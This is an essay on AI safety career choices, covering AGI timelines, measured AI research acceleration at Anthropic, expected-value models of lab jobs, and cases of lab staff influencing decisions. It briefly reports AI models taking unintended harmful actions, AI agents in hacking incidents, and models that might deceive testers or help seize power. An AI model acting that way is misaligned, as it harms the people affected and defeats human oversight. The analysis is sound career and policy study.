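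Recent experience is a reason not to rely on the late dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and things they had promised within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. But 18 months of good progress can't show how long the last obstacles to AGI will take to overcome. It seems reasonable to treat AGI by the early 2030s as likely enough to plan for, while giving real weight to a much later date.

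### AI that does AI research

Much of the case for early AGI dates rests on AI speeding up its own development. Anthropic says its AI model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company measured this itself, using its own models to rate the work. The share of work Claude leads is also weak evidence of how much faster the work goes.

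Better evidence came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, and took no payment from the company. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, measured by the company's own index of benchmark scores. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the reason.

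The headline estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

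Employees' own estimates are much higher. Staff using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right and progress depended only on labour, the models should be improving far more than twice as fast. Either the staff are overestimating their gains, or they still have to wait for chips and experiments. METR (2026) had already warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence, because of its sample size and wording and because people are bad at judging such gains.

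Even so, the November findings moved many people's forecasts. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation now puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human help, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. According to The Indian Express, human researchers still control the process at Anthropic and use the models mainly as assistants.

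This is discouraging for a junior researcher. New recruits usually get well-specified tasks, such as running an experiment somebody else designed, and METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled is about such tasks. A graduate who joins a lab's safety team in 2027 may find within a year or two that a model can do most of what the team hired her for. Her contribution would then depend on choosing good questions and noticing when the model's results are wrong, which people mostly learn by doing the junior work first. But someone with that judgement could direct hundreds of AI workers and get far more done than a researcher can today.

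The same trend could make simply being inside a lab more valuable. Anthropic has not released the models behind its acceleration, three of which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concedes in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge the rate because most of the research happens inside the labs. An employee may therefore learn of an important change months before a minister does. To turn that knowledge into influence, she needs a say within the company or permission to tell someone outside it, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that such permission would be narrow.

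### Whether to prepare or act now

Benjamin Todd's advice in 2026 starts from three scenarios, which he described to 80,000 Hours in May:

- **AGI by about 2030, perhaps as early as 2028 or 2029.** The labs automate AI research within a couple of years. Each could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers on existing chips and might get five years of progress in one. Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent.
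- **A slower version of the same story.** Bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s, and very powerful AI follows later in that decade.
- **A long plateau.** Current methods stop working or become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls, potentially for several decades.

Todd suggests that a new graduate should usually plan for the slower scenario, while a senior official, who has less to gain from further preparation, can concentrate on the next few years. A student who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029, but someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or even 100 times as able to help. Todd therefore thinks the young are often wrong to act as if AGI will come soonest, which some people recommend because the world would then be least prepared and each person's help would matter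 most.

A little algebra makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose someone prepares for *p* years, achieving nothing in the meantime, and each later year of her work is then worth *m* times what it would have been. Preparing pays if the period in which her work matters, counted from today, is longer than

*p* × *m* / (*m* − 1)

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd says that a year spent becoming 20 per cent more productive makes up for the lost work in roughly four or five years, so even somebody with a five-year horizon should do it. That estimate is slightly too optimistic, because with *p* = 1 and *m* = 1.2 the formula gives six years, including the year of preparation. For a 30 per cent gain, it gives a little over four.

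For the official who becomes ten times as effective after ten years, the formula gives 11.1 years. If she becomes 100 times as effective, it gives 10.1. The larger gain makes little difference because she still has to wait ten years for it. Someone starting that career in January 2027 needs her work to matter until at least early 2037, and more probably 2038. Real careers are less all-or-nothing, since a junior official can do useful things on the way up.

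Todd also says that the relevant date is the end of a person's most useful years, which may come well after AGI. In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, he expects unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives, so he recommends planning over four to 15 years. As a rough rule, he suggests that people under 24 lean towards building career capital and people over 30 towards using the skills they have. This advice assumes that people will still make the important decisions after AGI, but in the fastest scenarios they might not for long.

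### Policy influence in a few short periods

This arithmetic assumes that one year is much like another, but policy work is more uneven. Governments may ignore a proposal for years and then adopt it within weeks of a crisis. In March 2020, some of the people who shaped the response to Covid had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but knew the right people and reacted quickly. The financial crisis of September 2008 created a similar opportunity, and nobody could have planned a career around either date.

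AI policy may already be moving this way. After several hacking incidents by AI agents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, opposed it. An official with a workable plan for verifying a slowdown would have found more listeners that month than in the whole previous year.

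If most influence comes in such periods, a six-year doctorate is a risky way to prepare, because several of them might pass before it ends. Studying for a shorter time is less risky. Many questions in AI policy are so new and narrow that a determined person can read nearly everything on one of them in a few months. Some newcomers have become leading experts on such a question within a year, but there is no count of the people who tried and failed. A person also needs to be free to leave their job when one of these periods begins, which is harder for someone waiting for shares to vest.

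### A job that starts in January 2027

Suppose a 25-year-old receives an offer from a lab that includes shares vesting evenly over four years. She considers three plans. She could take a safety job and start useful work at once, producing 1 unit of effect a year. She could turn the lab down and train for two years, after which she would produce 1.5 units a year. Or she could take a better-paid lab job that has no direct effect on safety, leave in January 2031 with all her shares, and start an organisation that produces 2 units a year. For simplicity, her efforts count only until AGI arrives.

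| Plan | AGI at the end of 2029 | AGI at the end of 2033 | AGI at the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work now | 3 useful years, 3 units | 7 useful years, 7 units | 24 useful years, 24 units |
| Train first | 1 useful year, 1.5 units | 5 useful years, 7.5 units | 22 useful years, 33 units |
| Wait for the shares | 0 useful years, 0 units | 3 useful years, 6 units | 20 useful years, 40 units |

Each plan has the best result under one of the dates. Since she doesn't know the date, she has to multiply each plan's result under each date by the probability of that date, then add up the products for each plan. The last column below shows a fourth plan, in which she works now and starts two years of training at the end of 2029 if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

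| Chance of 2029 / 2033 / 2050 | Work now | Train first | Wait for the shares | Work now, train in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 6.3 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% / 30% / 50% | 14.7 | 19.1 | 21.8 | 18.2 |

Waiting for the shares is the best plan only if she thinks AGI is probably far off, which is an odd view for someone who took the job because she expected AGI soon. In the other two rows, she does best by working now and postponing the training, because she gives up little if AGI comes late and keeps her three useful years if it comes early.

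The middle row is close, and different assumptions could easily change the order. More than half the value of training first comes from the 10 per cent chance that she has until 2050. If a year's work is worth three times as much when AGI comes in 2029, because so few people are ready, working now rises to 9.9 units and training first only to 8.3. But if her efforts still count for two years after AGI, the 2029 column becomes 5, 4.5 and 2 units, and she loses much less by training first.

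The safety job also comes with vesting shares. If AGI arrives at the end of 2029, she will have done three years of useful work and will own three-quarters of her grant, though she may not have been able to sell any of it. She would lose all three years only if she had chosen a job for the shares alone. A trader at a quant firm who donates her cash pay as she earns it doesn't have to wait, because her money can fund other people's work from 2027. If she plans to save for four years and then choose a cause, the same three dates matter for her plan.

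## What a job at an AI lab adds and what it speeds up

The example above counted only the benefits of a safety job. But almost every job at a lab also helps the company build more powerful models, and somebody who thinks such models are dangerous has to subtract that harm from the good she does. If the models arrive a year earlier, safety researchers have a year less to learn how to control them, and governments a year less to pass laws. 80,000 Hours calls this argument "very powerful", though it allows several exceptions. How much to subtract depends mostly on the job.

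### What each kind of job does

Safety researchers at a lab can study models that outsiders haven't seen, with far more computing power than a university has. They also have plenty of problems to work on. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists 88 risk factors, the first of which is that its models have behaved in unintended ways and may take harmful actions nobody asked for.

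Safety work can also speed up AI development, because a model that does what people want is a better product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. This safety technique also made chatbots good enough to sell. Similarly, a test for dangerous abilities gives developers a score to improve, and research into a model's inner workings may suggest a cheaper design. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of this research still lowers risk on balance, but says people disagree strongly about which parts do. It has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles, so a recruit should check what work she would be doing.

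Security staff have a stronger case. A criminal group or hostile government that stole a model's weights could strip out the safeguards, and a lab that lost its lead this way would feel less able to slow down. 80,000 Hours thinks securing powerful systems is probably good however responsible the company is. Good security does protect the profits that pay for the next model, but strict controls inconvenience researchers and may slow them down.

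A few people writing one lab's safety policy can affect other companies too. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy linking its precautions to how capable its models become, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year, apparently following its example. But a respectable policy also reassures customers and government ministers, which makes it easier for the lab to keep developing AI. When the same staff advise governments, they help their company shape the laws that will bind it and its competitors.

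Pretraining is the long first stage of a model's training. Staff there make training runs larger or more efficient, and 80,000 Hours judged in 2024 that this scaling did most to bring AGI closer. The usual defence of this work is that delaying it can also be dangerous. If labs held back while the world's stock of chips kept growing, someone could later use all those chips at once and cause a sudden jump in progress, leaving little time to study models just short of the dangerous level.

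This defence assumes that the stock of chips grows whatever the labs do, which is hard to believe in 2026. Mint reports that Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion. Manufacturers build factories because of orders like these, so a slower industry would have fewer chips. Another defence is that a careful company in the lead can keep reckless ones from setting the pace, but this works only for someone who has found a company she trusts to do that.

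After pretraining, other teams train the model further, and product teams build applications with it. In its 2024 review, 80,000 Hours reported that people generally saw this work as less likely to bring AGI closer. That view is now hard to defend, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model a few weeks later, and labs have since made their models much better at mathematics and programming through further training.

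Better AI products also help build their successors. Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that it increasingly runs experiments and prepares training data. Making Claude a better programmer therefore speeds up the development of its successor. This work may also help safety, because Anthropic uses Claude to automate safety audits. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that using AI in its own research may make its models advance faster than its safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

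Sales, finance and marketing staff speed up AI development through money. Anthropic's revenue over the past year was $6.6 million per employee. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which is about 55 cents per dollar of revenue. That averages out to roughly $3.6 million of computing a year per employee. The next salesperson probably adds much less than the average, and a company with $112.4 billion in cash doesn't need her sales to buy more chips. But her job does very little good to offset the acceleration unless the company's success is itself good for the world. The case is stronger for an operations manager who helps a safety team get its work adopted.

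### What 80,000 Hours advises and how its tone changed

The 80,000 Hours review sorts jobs in much the same way. It recommends "steering clear" of research that makes models more powerful, and of business, communications, recruitment and operations jobs, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structure enough to be enthusiastic about its success. It considers it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work that has bringing AGI sooner as a primary effect, until somebody knows how to build AGI safely. But it says the good a person does can sometimes outweigh the acceleration.

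80,000 Hours based this advice on three surveys of people it considers experts. The first asked about jobs that advance capabilities, and the other two were follow-ups. The review links only to the first survey's answers, so readers can't tell how far the others support its conclusions.

80,000 Hours has kept the verdict "it's complicated" since the first edition of its advice in June 2023, but the advice has become stricter. In that edition, it said that many lab roles had high potential for reducing risk, and it listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to safety among the attractions. It expected many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, to be harmless or even useful. It thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and it didn't choose among them.

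In August 2024, 80,000 Hours revised its review of working at AI companies, changing "many" roles to "some". It removed the chance to shape the lab from its list of attractions and said that this probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. The jobs to avoid, which had mainly been research on training efficiency, marketing, commercial work and fundraising, now also included design, human resources and operations. The review also added a warning that pay and colleagues can make it harder to think clearly about risk. 80,000 Hours explained that events since the first edition had made it more concerned about working at these companies. The revised review gives particular attention to OpenAI, where the board had dismissed Sam Altman and then failed to keep him out, and where several senior safety researchers had resigned.

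In September 2026, 80,000 Hours still gave August 2024 as the date of the review's last substantial update, although someone had added a line about events in 2025. The review therefore predates models that write most of a lab's code. Its caution is probably less outdated than its ranking of technical jobs.

### How eleven anonymous experts split

For 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, Benjamin Hilton asked 22 people in 2023 whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that also advances capabilities. He chose people with a range of views who he thought were well informed, and eleven replied. Because he picked them partly for their differing views, the split among them doesn't show what most experts think, but their reasons are useful.

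On a rough count, four were against such jobs by default, three thought the benefits for an individual usually outweighed the harm, and the other four said it depended on the work or the person. One of the last group would avoid any work that removes a bottleneck to AGI, such as making large models cheaper to train, but told students not to worry because most student projects have little effect. Another thought capabilities work at a major lab was probably worthwhile for someone who could make the labs trust one another more, and advised people who couldn't judge such social questions to stay out of capabilities research altogether.

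Much of the disagreement was about how much time matters. One opponent imagined a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and ten years with one, in a world that survives only five years after AGI arrives. Half the problem can be solved in those five years, so the other half must be solved before AGI arrives, which takes ten years. If AGI arrives in nine years instead, a twentieth of the problem is still unsolved when the five years end. In this scenario, each year lost before AGI leaves more of the problem unsolved, and brilliant work later can't make up for it.

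One expert who supported this route doubted that bringing AGI forward today reduces safety much. The expert argued that companies already have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to do capabilities work, so one more recruit makes little difference. About 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, and adding one raises the number by 1/6,000. The recruit, meanwhile, might learn skills that safety research will need later, or become senior enough to influence how a lab behaves. The expert also thought the line between safety and capabilities research was too blurred to guide many decisions. Even a pure advance in safety can do harm if it hides a deeper fault or persuades a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

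The fraction of 1/6,000 should be compared with a safety researcher's share of her own field, which is also tiny. NeurIPS authors are also a strange group to divide by, because most of them have never worked on a frontier model. Another of the experts held that a few top researchers account for a large part of progress, and that someone that good who chooses safety over capabilities both speeds up safety and slows capabilities.

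Publication mattered a lot to two of the four opponents. A person who improves a model at a secretive company helps that company, but publishing the method would help every competitor too. One of the two opponents would accept a job at a company that stayed behind the frontier and kept its research private. The other made an exception for a team that focused on safety and already refused to publish.

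### The case for always refusing

Some people in AI safety advise every engineer who asks against joining a frontier lab. They think labs mainly produce progress towards superhuman machines, and that no lab is on course to make those machines safe. If they are right, a lab's safety research mainly makes its products more useful and its plans more respectable, so even an honest safety researcher who never works on capabilities contributes to the harm.

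They also dispute the usual reasons for joining. A confidentiality agreement may stop researchers from sharing what they discover inside a lab. Labs are poor places to learn, they say, with high turnover and little mentoring, and anyone good enough to get in could already do useful research elsewhere. They think people have already tried to change the company from within and failed because of commercial pressure.

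They care most about whether a company would notice that its safety work was failing and stop. Anthropic's listing documents give them some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's business plan centers on getting AI to improve itself, because the company expects to lose to rivals otherwise, and that it won't slow down on its own. One would expect this from a company in a race, and it makes any plan that depends on a unilateral pause look weak.

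Defenders of lab jobs reply that somebody inside has to put safety research into practice. If outsiders solved the problem and no lab had people who understood the solution, their work might go unused. People who refuse these jobs answer that a lab's ordinary engineers could follow good enough instructions. That seems optimistic, since most research needs a lot of adaptation before it works on a new model.

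Another reply is that people who refuse lab jobs are too sure the labs will fail. If a lab has even a 20 per cent chance of making superhuman AI safe, raising it to 20.01 per cent would be an extraordinary achievement for one employee. How much that improves the overall chance depends on who else might succeed. Suppose independent researchers would have an 80 per cent chance if they had enough time, the two chances are independent, and success by either group is sufficient. The employee's 0.01 percentage points matter only in the 20 per cent of cases where the independent researchers fail, so she adds 0.002 points to the overall chance. If her work also shortens the time available and lowers the independent researchers' chance by 0.0025 points, that matters in the 80 per cent of cases where the lab fails. The loss is also 0.002 points, so her net effect is zero.

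If the independent researchers' chance were only 20 per cent, her contribution would be worth 0.008 points, and she could lower it by up to 0.01 points before doing net harm. People tend to favour joining if they think safety will come from hands-on work with the latest models, and refusing if they think it needs a slower and more theoretical science. The advice always to refuse therefore rests on a pessimistic view of current safety methods. Many people who worry about AI don't share that view, but somebody who does has good reason to follow the advice.

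### Why Joe Carlsmith joined anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied AI risk for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. In November 2025 he went to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out what character and values Claude should have. He explains his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and is unusually frank about the reasons against the move.

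He thought this might be the best way he could help, mainly because the job suited him so well. He had also written about AI safety from a distance for years and wanted to see how his ideas fared in practice. He acknowledges the obvious objection that the worst danger comes from an AI that ignores its instructions, and better instructions won't stop it. But he thinks an AI could also cause a disaster by following flawed instructions, much as King Midas was ruined by getting exactly what he asked for. There may be many cases between clear obedience and clear disobedience, and the wording of the instructions could affect how well training works. Instructions also matter for other dangers, such as an AI helping someone seize power.

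Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He expects the company to do some useful things that only a leading company can do, such as showing the public credible evidence of danger. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he admits the comparison is tricky because he also has to imagine what all its staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would require a large sacrifice.

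He also doesn't think that judging the company is enough to judge the job. By default, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing, so someone at a harmful company should expect to do harm. But a particular person's work can counteract that harm. He knows safety researchers at companies he trusts less than Anthropic, and believes they are right to be there.

He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and says Anthropic could play an important part in that. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the best available plan is to get lucky or to have AIs that people only partly trust solve the problem in a hurry. He thinks a wiser world would forbid all these companies, including Anthropic, from trying to build it. He also worries that Anthropic has already absorbed too much of the field's talent, and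 accepts that he is making this worse.

One reader commented that this looked like a full justification for not taking the job, and thought Carlsmith would do more good campaigning for an international treaty. But someone can consistently believe that nobody should be building a technology and that, since several companies are building it, someone careful should help write its instructions. Carlsmith doesn't think closing Anthropic would stop the race, because some competitors would carry on.

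His argument, however, supports only one man taking a job that few others could do, in a part of the company directly linked to safety. It doesn't justify an engineer accepting an offer to make training runs 2 per cent cheaper. She would need a similar account of what she in particular would add, and an equally honest list of objections.

### Would someone else do the work?

A lab that is growing very fast will probably hire two good engineers if it finds two. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK, a net gain of more than 200 people a month. Many people who take capabilities jobs say that the lab would otherwise have hired someone else. This can be true of a single post, as it was for Ana and Ben, but it is less convincing for a company growing this fast.

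Even when a lab has only one opening, the runner-up can still work elsewhere in the industry. Suppose Ana takes a pretraining job at one lab, and Ben, who would otherwise have got it, goes to another. The first lab gains only the difference between what Ana and Ben would contribute, but the industry gains a whole engineer. Ana is therefore less replaceable to the industry than to her employer, and the arrival of AGI depends on the industry's speed.

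People also tend to apply the excuse selectively. A recruit who says her harm doesn't count because somebody else would have done it should say the same of her good work. She may have a reason to treat them differently, since a lab might have a hundred applicants who could improve its training code and very few who understand how a model might deceive its testers, but that is an argument for taking the safety job.

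Another objection is moral. 80,000 Hours says that common sense gives a strong reason not to do harmful work oneself, even if someone else would do it anyway. Most people would accept this about selling drugs to children, and wouldn't excuse a dealer because someone else would have sold them. How far it applies to a lab job depends on whether the work is harmful, which people disagree about.

### An estimate of the hours

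A rough calculation helps to show how large the effect of one person might be. Neither the headcount reported from Anthropic's filing nor its cover pages give the number of technical staff, so suppose that 40 per cent of the 5,300 employees work on making models more capable. That gives 2,120 people. The time by which one of them brings AGI closer in a year of work is then, in hours,

8,760 × (*e* / *N*) × *q* × (1 − *r*)

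where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and *N* is the technical headcount. The letter *e* stands for the percentage by which progress speeds up when the headcount rises by 1 per cent. It is less than 1 because extra staff still have to share the same chips. Her output compared with the average colleague's is *q*, and *r* is the share of it that would have happened without her. All the values below are guesses.

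| Case | *e* | *q* | *r* | Acceleration per year of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average recruit | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 37 minutes |
| An average recruit, and the post would otherwise stay empty | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 74 minutes |
| Chips limit progress and the runner-up is nearly as good | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.5 minutes |
| A star worth 50 colleagues, hard to replace | 0.3 | 50 | 0.1 | 56 hours |

The star's figure is more than 1,000 times the smallest one. An average recruit can reasonably assume that she brings AGI closer by somewhere between a few minutes and a couple of hours a year, but that range doesn't hold for someone exceptional. One expert in the anonymous survey raised the possibility that a single insight could bring AGI six months closer. That is 4,380 hours, which an average recruit would take about 7,000 years to contribute.

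The formula also assumes that an hour gained by Anthropic is an hour gained by everybody. This makes the estimate too high if another lab gets to AGI first. The estimate could be too low if competitors race harder in response or copy what Anthropic learns, although 80,000 Hours points out that labs also compete for the same chips, staff and investors. Code output per engineer has risen more than 45-fold since 2024 as Claude's role has grown, but if every engineer has the same help, she is still one person in 2,120. Claude's role would matter more if the lab could give it her work when she turned the job down. Rai reports that since April the company's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, has been worth more each month than its staff costs excluding shares. A lab that can spend so much on AI labour may lose less each year by not having an ordinary engineer, which would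 push *r* towards 1.

For comparison, we can apply the same formula, with the same *e* and *r*, to a safety job. If 1,000 people in the world do safety research, an average safety researcher adds the equivalent of 79 minutes of the whole field's work each year. If AGI arrives an hour earlier, the field loses an hour of that work, so we can compare the two effects directly. If a tenth of her research also helps capabilities, that brings AGI closer by just under four minutes, and she adds about 21 times as much safety research as she takes away.

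That comparison understates the value of delay, which also gives legislators, security engineers and everyone else more time. The lab job is still worthwhile unless an hour of delay is worth more than 21 hours of the field's research. But she might otherwise have done safety research at an independent organisation whose work doesn't help capabilities. If she would have been 80 per cent as productive there, the lab job adds only 16 minutes of the field's research a year, and it is worthwhile only if an hour of delay is worth less than about four hours of that research.

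The guesses about *e* and *r* have little effect on this result because they appear on both sides and largely cancel out. The result depends instead on how useful safety research at a lab is and how valuable delay is. Someone who thinks such research achieves nothing would replace the 79 minutes with zero and refuse any job that speeds up AGI at all. The expert who thought bringing AGI forward reduces safety only slightly would replace the four minutes with something close to zero, and a more accurate headcount would not narrow the disagreement between them.

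The calculation is less favourable for people who take a capabilities job to learn skills for later. Suppose an engineer spends two years in pretraining, which brings AGI 74 minutes closer and makes her 20 per cent better at her next job, in safety. The improvement advances safety research by an extra 16 minutes a year, so she needs almost five years to make up for the acceleration, even if an hour of delay is worth no more than an hour of research. If she could have started the safety job straight away, she also has to make up for two lost years of safety work, which takes nearly 15 years in total. But if pretraining was her only way into safety research, all 79 minutes a year from her safety work count in favour of the pretraining job, and she makes up the loss within a year of starting in safety.

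## Whether people inside a lab change its decisions

An employee can also matter by changing what her lab does. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks (1,008 hours). An average recruit to its capabilities staff brings AGI closer by perhaps 37 to 74 minutes a year. Someone whose arguments raised the chance of that delay by one percentage point could take credit for about ten hours of it, enough to offset at least eight years of an average recruit's work. But few people can have had that much effect. If staff pressure had been the only cause and all 5,300 employees had contributed equally, each could take credit for 11 minutes of the delay.

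Claims of influence are hard to check. A convincing case needs a decision that changed, a record of who pressed for the change beforehand, and no simpler cause such as a scandal, a regulator or a competitor. For example, if a company postpones a launch after its engineers ask it to, but a regulator threatened a fine the day before, the engineers may have made no difference. Hardly any of the known cases at AI labs meet all three conditions.

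### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

AI lab staff made their largest show of power in defence of a chief executive. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. OpenAI announced Altman's return less than a week after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

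The decision changed, as the employees who signed had wanted. Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return, but their threats were credible largely because the staff were willing to leave. So the staff did influence the decision, but the case is a poor precedent for a safety researcher. Nearly all the staff were on the same side, a rich company had offered to hire them all, and many of them stood to lose a planned sale of their shares. The board's power to dismiss the chief executive was also one of OpenAI's main safeguards against putting profit before its mission, and the staff showed that the board could hardly use it.

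A smaller group with a safety aim had much less success. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported later that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received the promised share.

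Sutskever was a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Leike ran the team, so lack of rank can't explain the outcome. They had won a public promise but had no means of enforcing it once product teams wanted the same chips. Their resignations drew a lot of attention to the problem but didn't get the team its computing power, and the company lost two of the most senior people who had been arguing for it.

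80,000 Hours suggests that an employee can still act as part of an organisation's conscience, especially at a small company, by complaining internally, blowing the whistle or resigning, but adds that these steps often make no difference and can backfire. A newer guide, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, is more hopeful and claims dozens of examples of current and former staff using their leverage. It names three from OpenAI. In one, employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, publicly and privately, and obtained clarifications and commitments. This was some success, but the guide doesn't describe the commitments. The other two are Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster. Their cases are better evidence that working at a lab builds career capital than that staff can influence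 it from inside, because both did the work the guide praises after they had left.

### How one lab's policy reached the others

The spread of Anthropic's 2023 safety policy to OpenAI and Google DeepMind is the usual example of a few people at one lab changing what other labs do, though governments were also asking for such policies. Britain had invited the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI published its framework that December. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies at a second summit, in Seoul, promised to produce such frameworks. Anthropic's staff probably influenced what the other labs' frameworks contained and how soon they appeared, but it is less clear whether those labs would have published them anyway.

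Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one way responsible practices spread between companies in an essay that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When a recruit joins because of such a practice, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down. He claims that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that candidates need to fit in at Anthropic, so they may cite the practice because Anthropic wants to hear it. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Amodei also has an interest in believing that his company improves its competitors. Still, anyone with two offers can use this form of influence, whatever their seniority, including someone who turns Anthropic down.

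Labs copy each other's promises more readily than they carry them out. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon promised the same. According to Mowshowitz, both are doing useful things but neither gives the full access it promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

A company can also withdraw a policy. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its own safety policy and dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Some staff may have agreed, since a pause by one lab may achieve little if its competitors carry on. But an employee who had joined because of the pledge had no way to hold the company to it. Writing such a policy gives staff influence only for as long as the leadership wants to keep the policy.

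People who write a lab's safety framework can affect what it does in an emergency. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI stopped any work on its unreleased Astra model that didn't meet new security requirements. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said it was applying its framework for dangerous capabilities. The people who drafted the first version in 2023 had decided what kind of evidence should trigger stricter controls. They probably deserve some of the credit, though by August 2026 OpenAI had suffered an embarrassing security failure and would have had to do something anyway.

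### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,200. The signatories thought that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" that progress.

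The letter's signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this made the letter effective, because people could sign it without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. The signatories did hold different views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the resulting controls wouldn't become excessive. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, so people outside the labs share the credit for it.

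Andrew Trask counted the signatures on the evening of the launch and compared them with each company's employee count on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares are far smaller than the nine-tenths of OpenAI's staff who demanded Altman's return, and this time nobody threatened to resign. But the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) include Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support. An ordinary engineer who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with her bosses, which took little courage and put little pressure on them.

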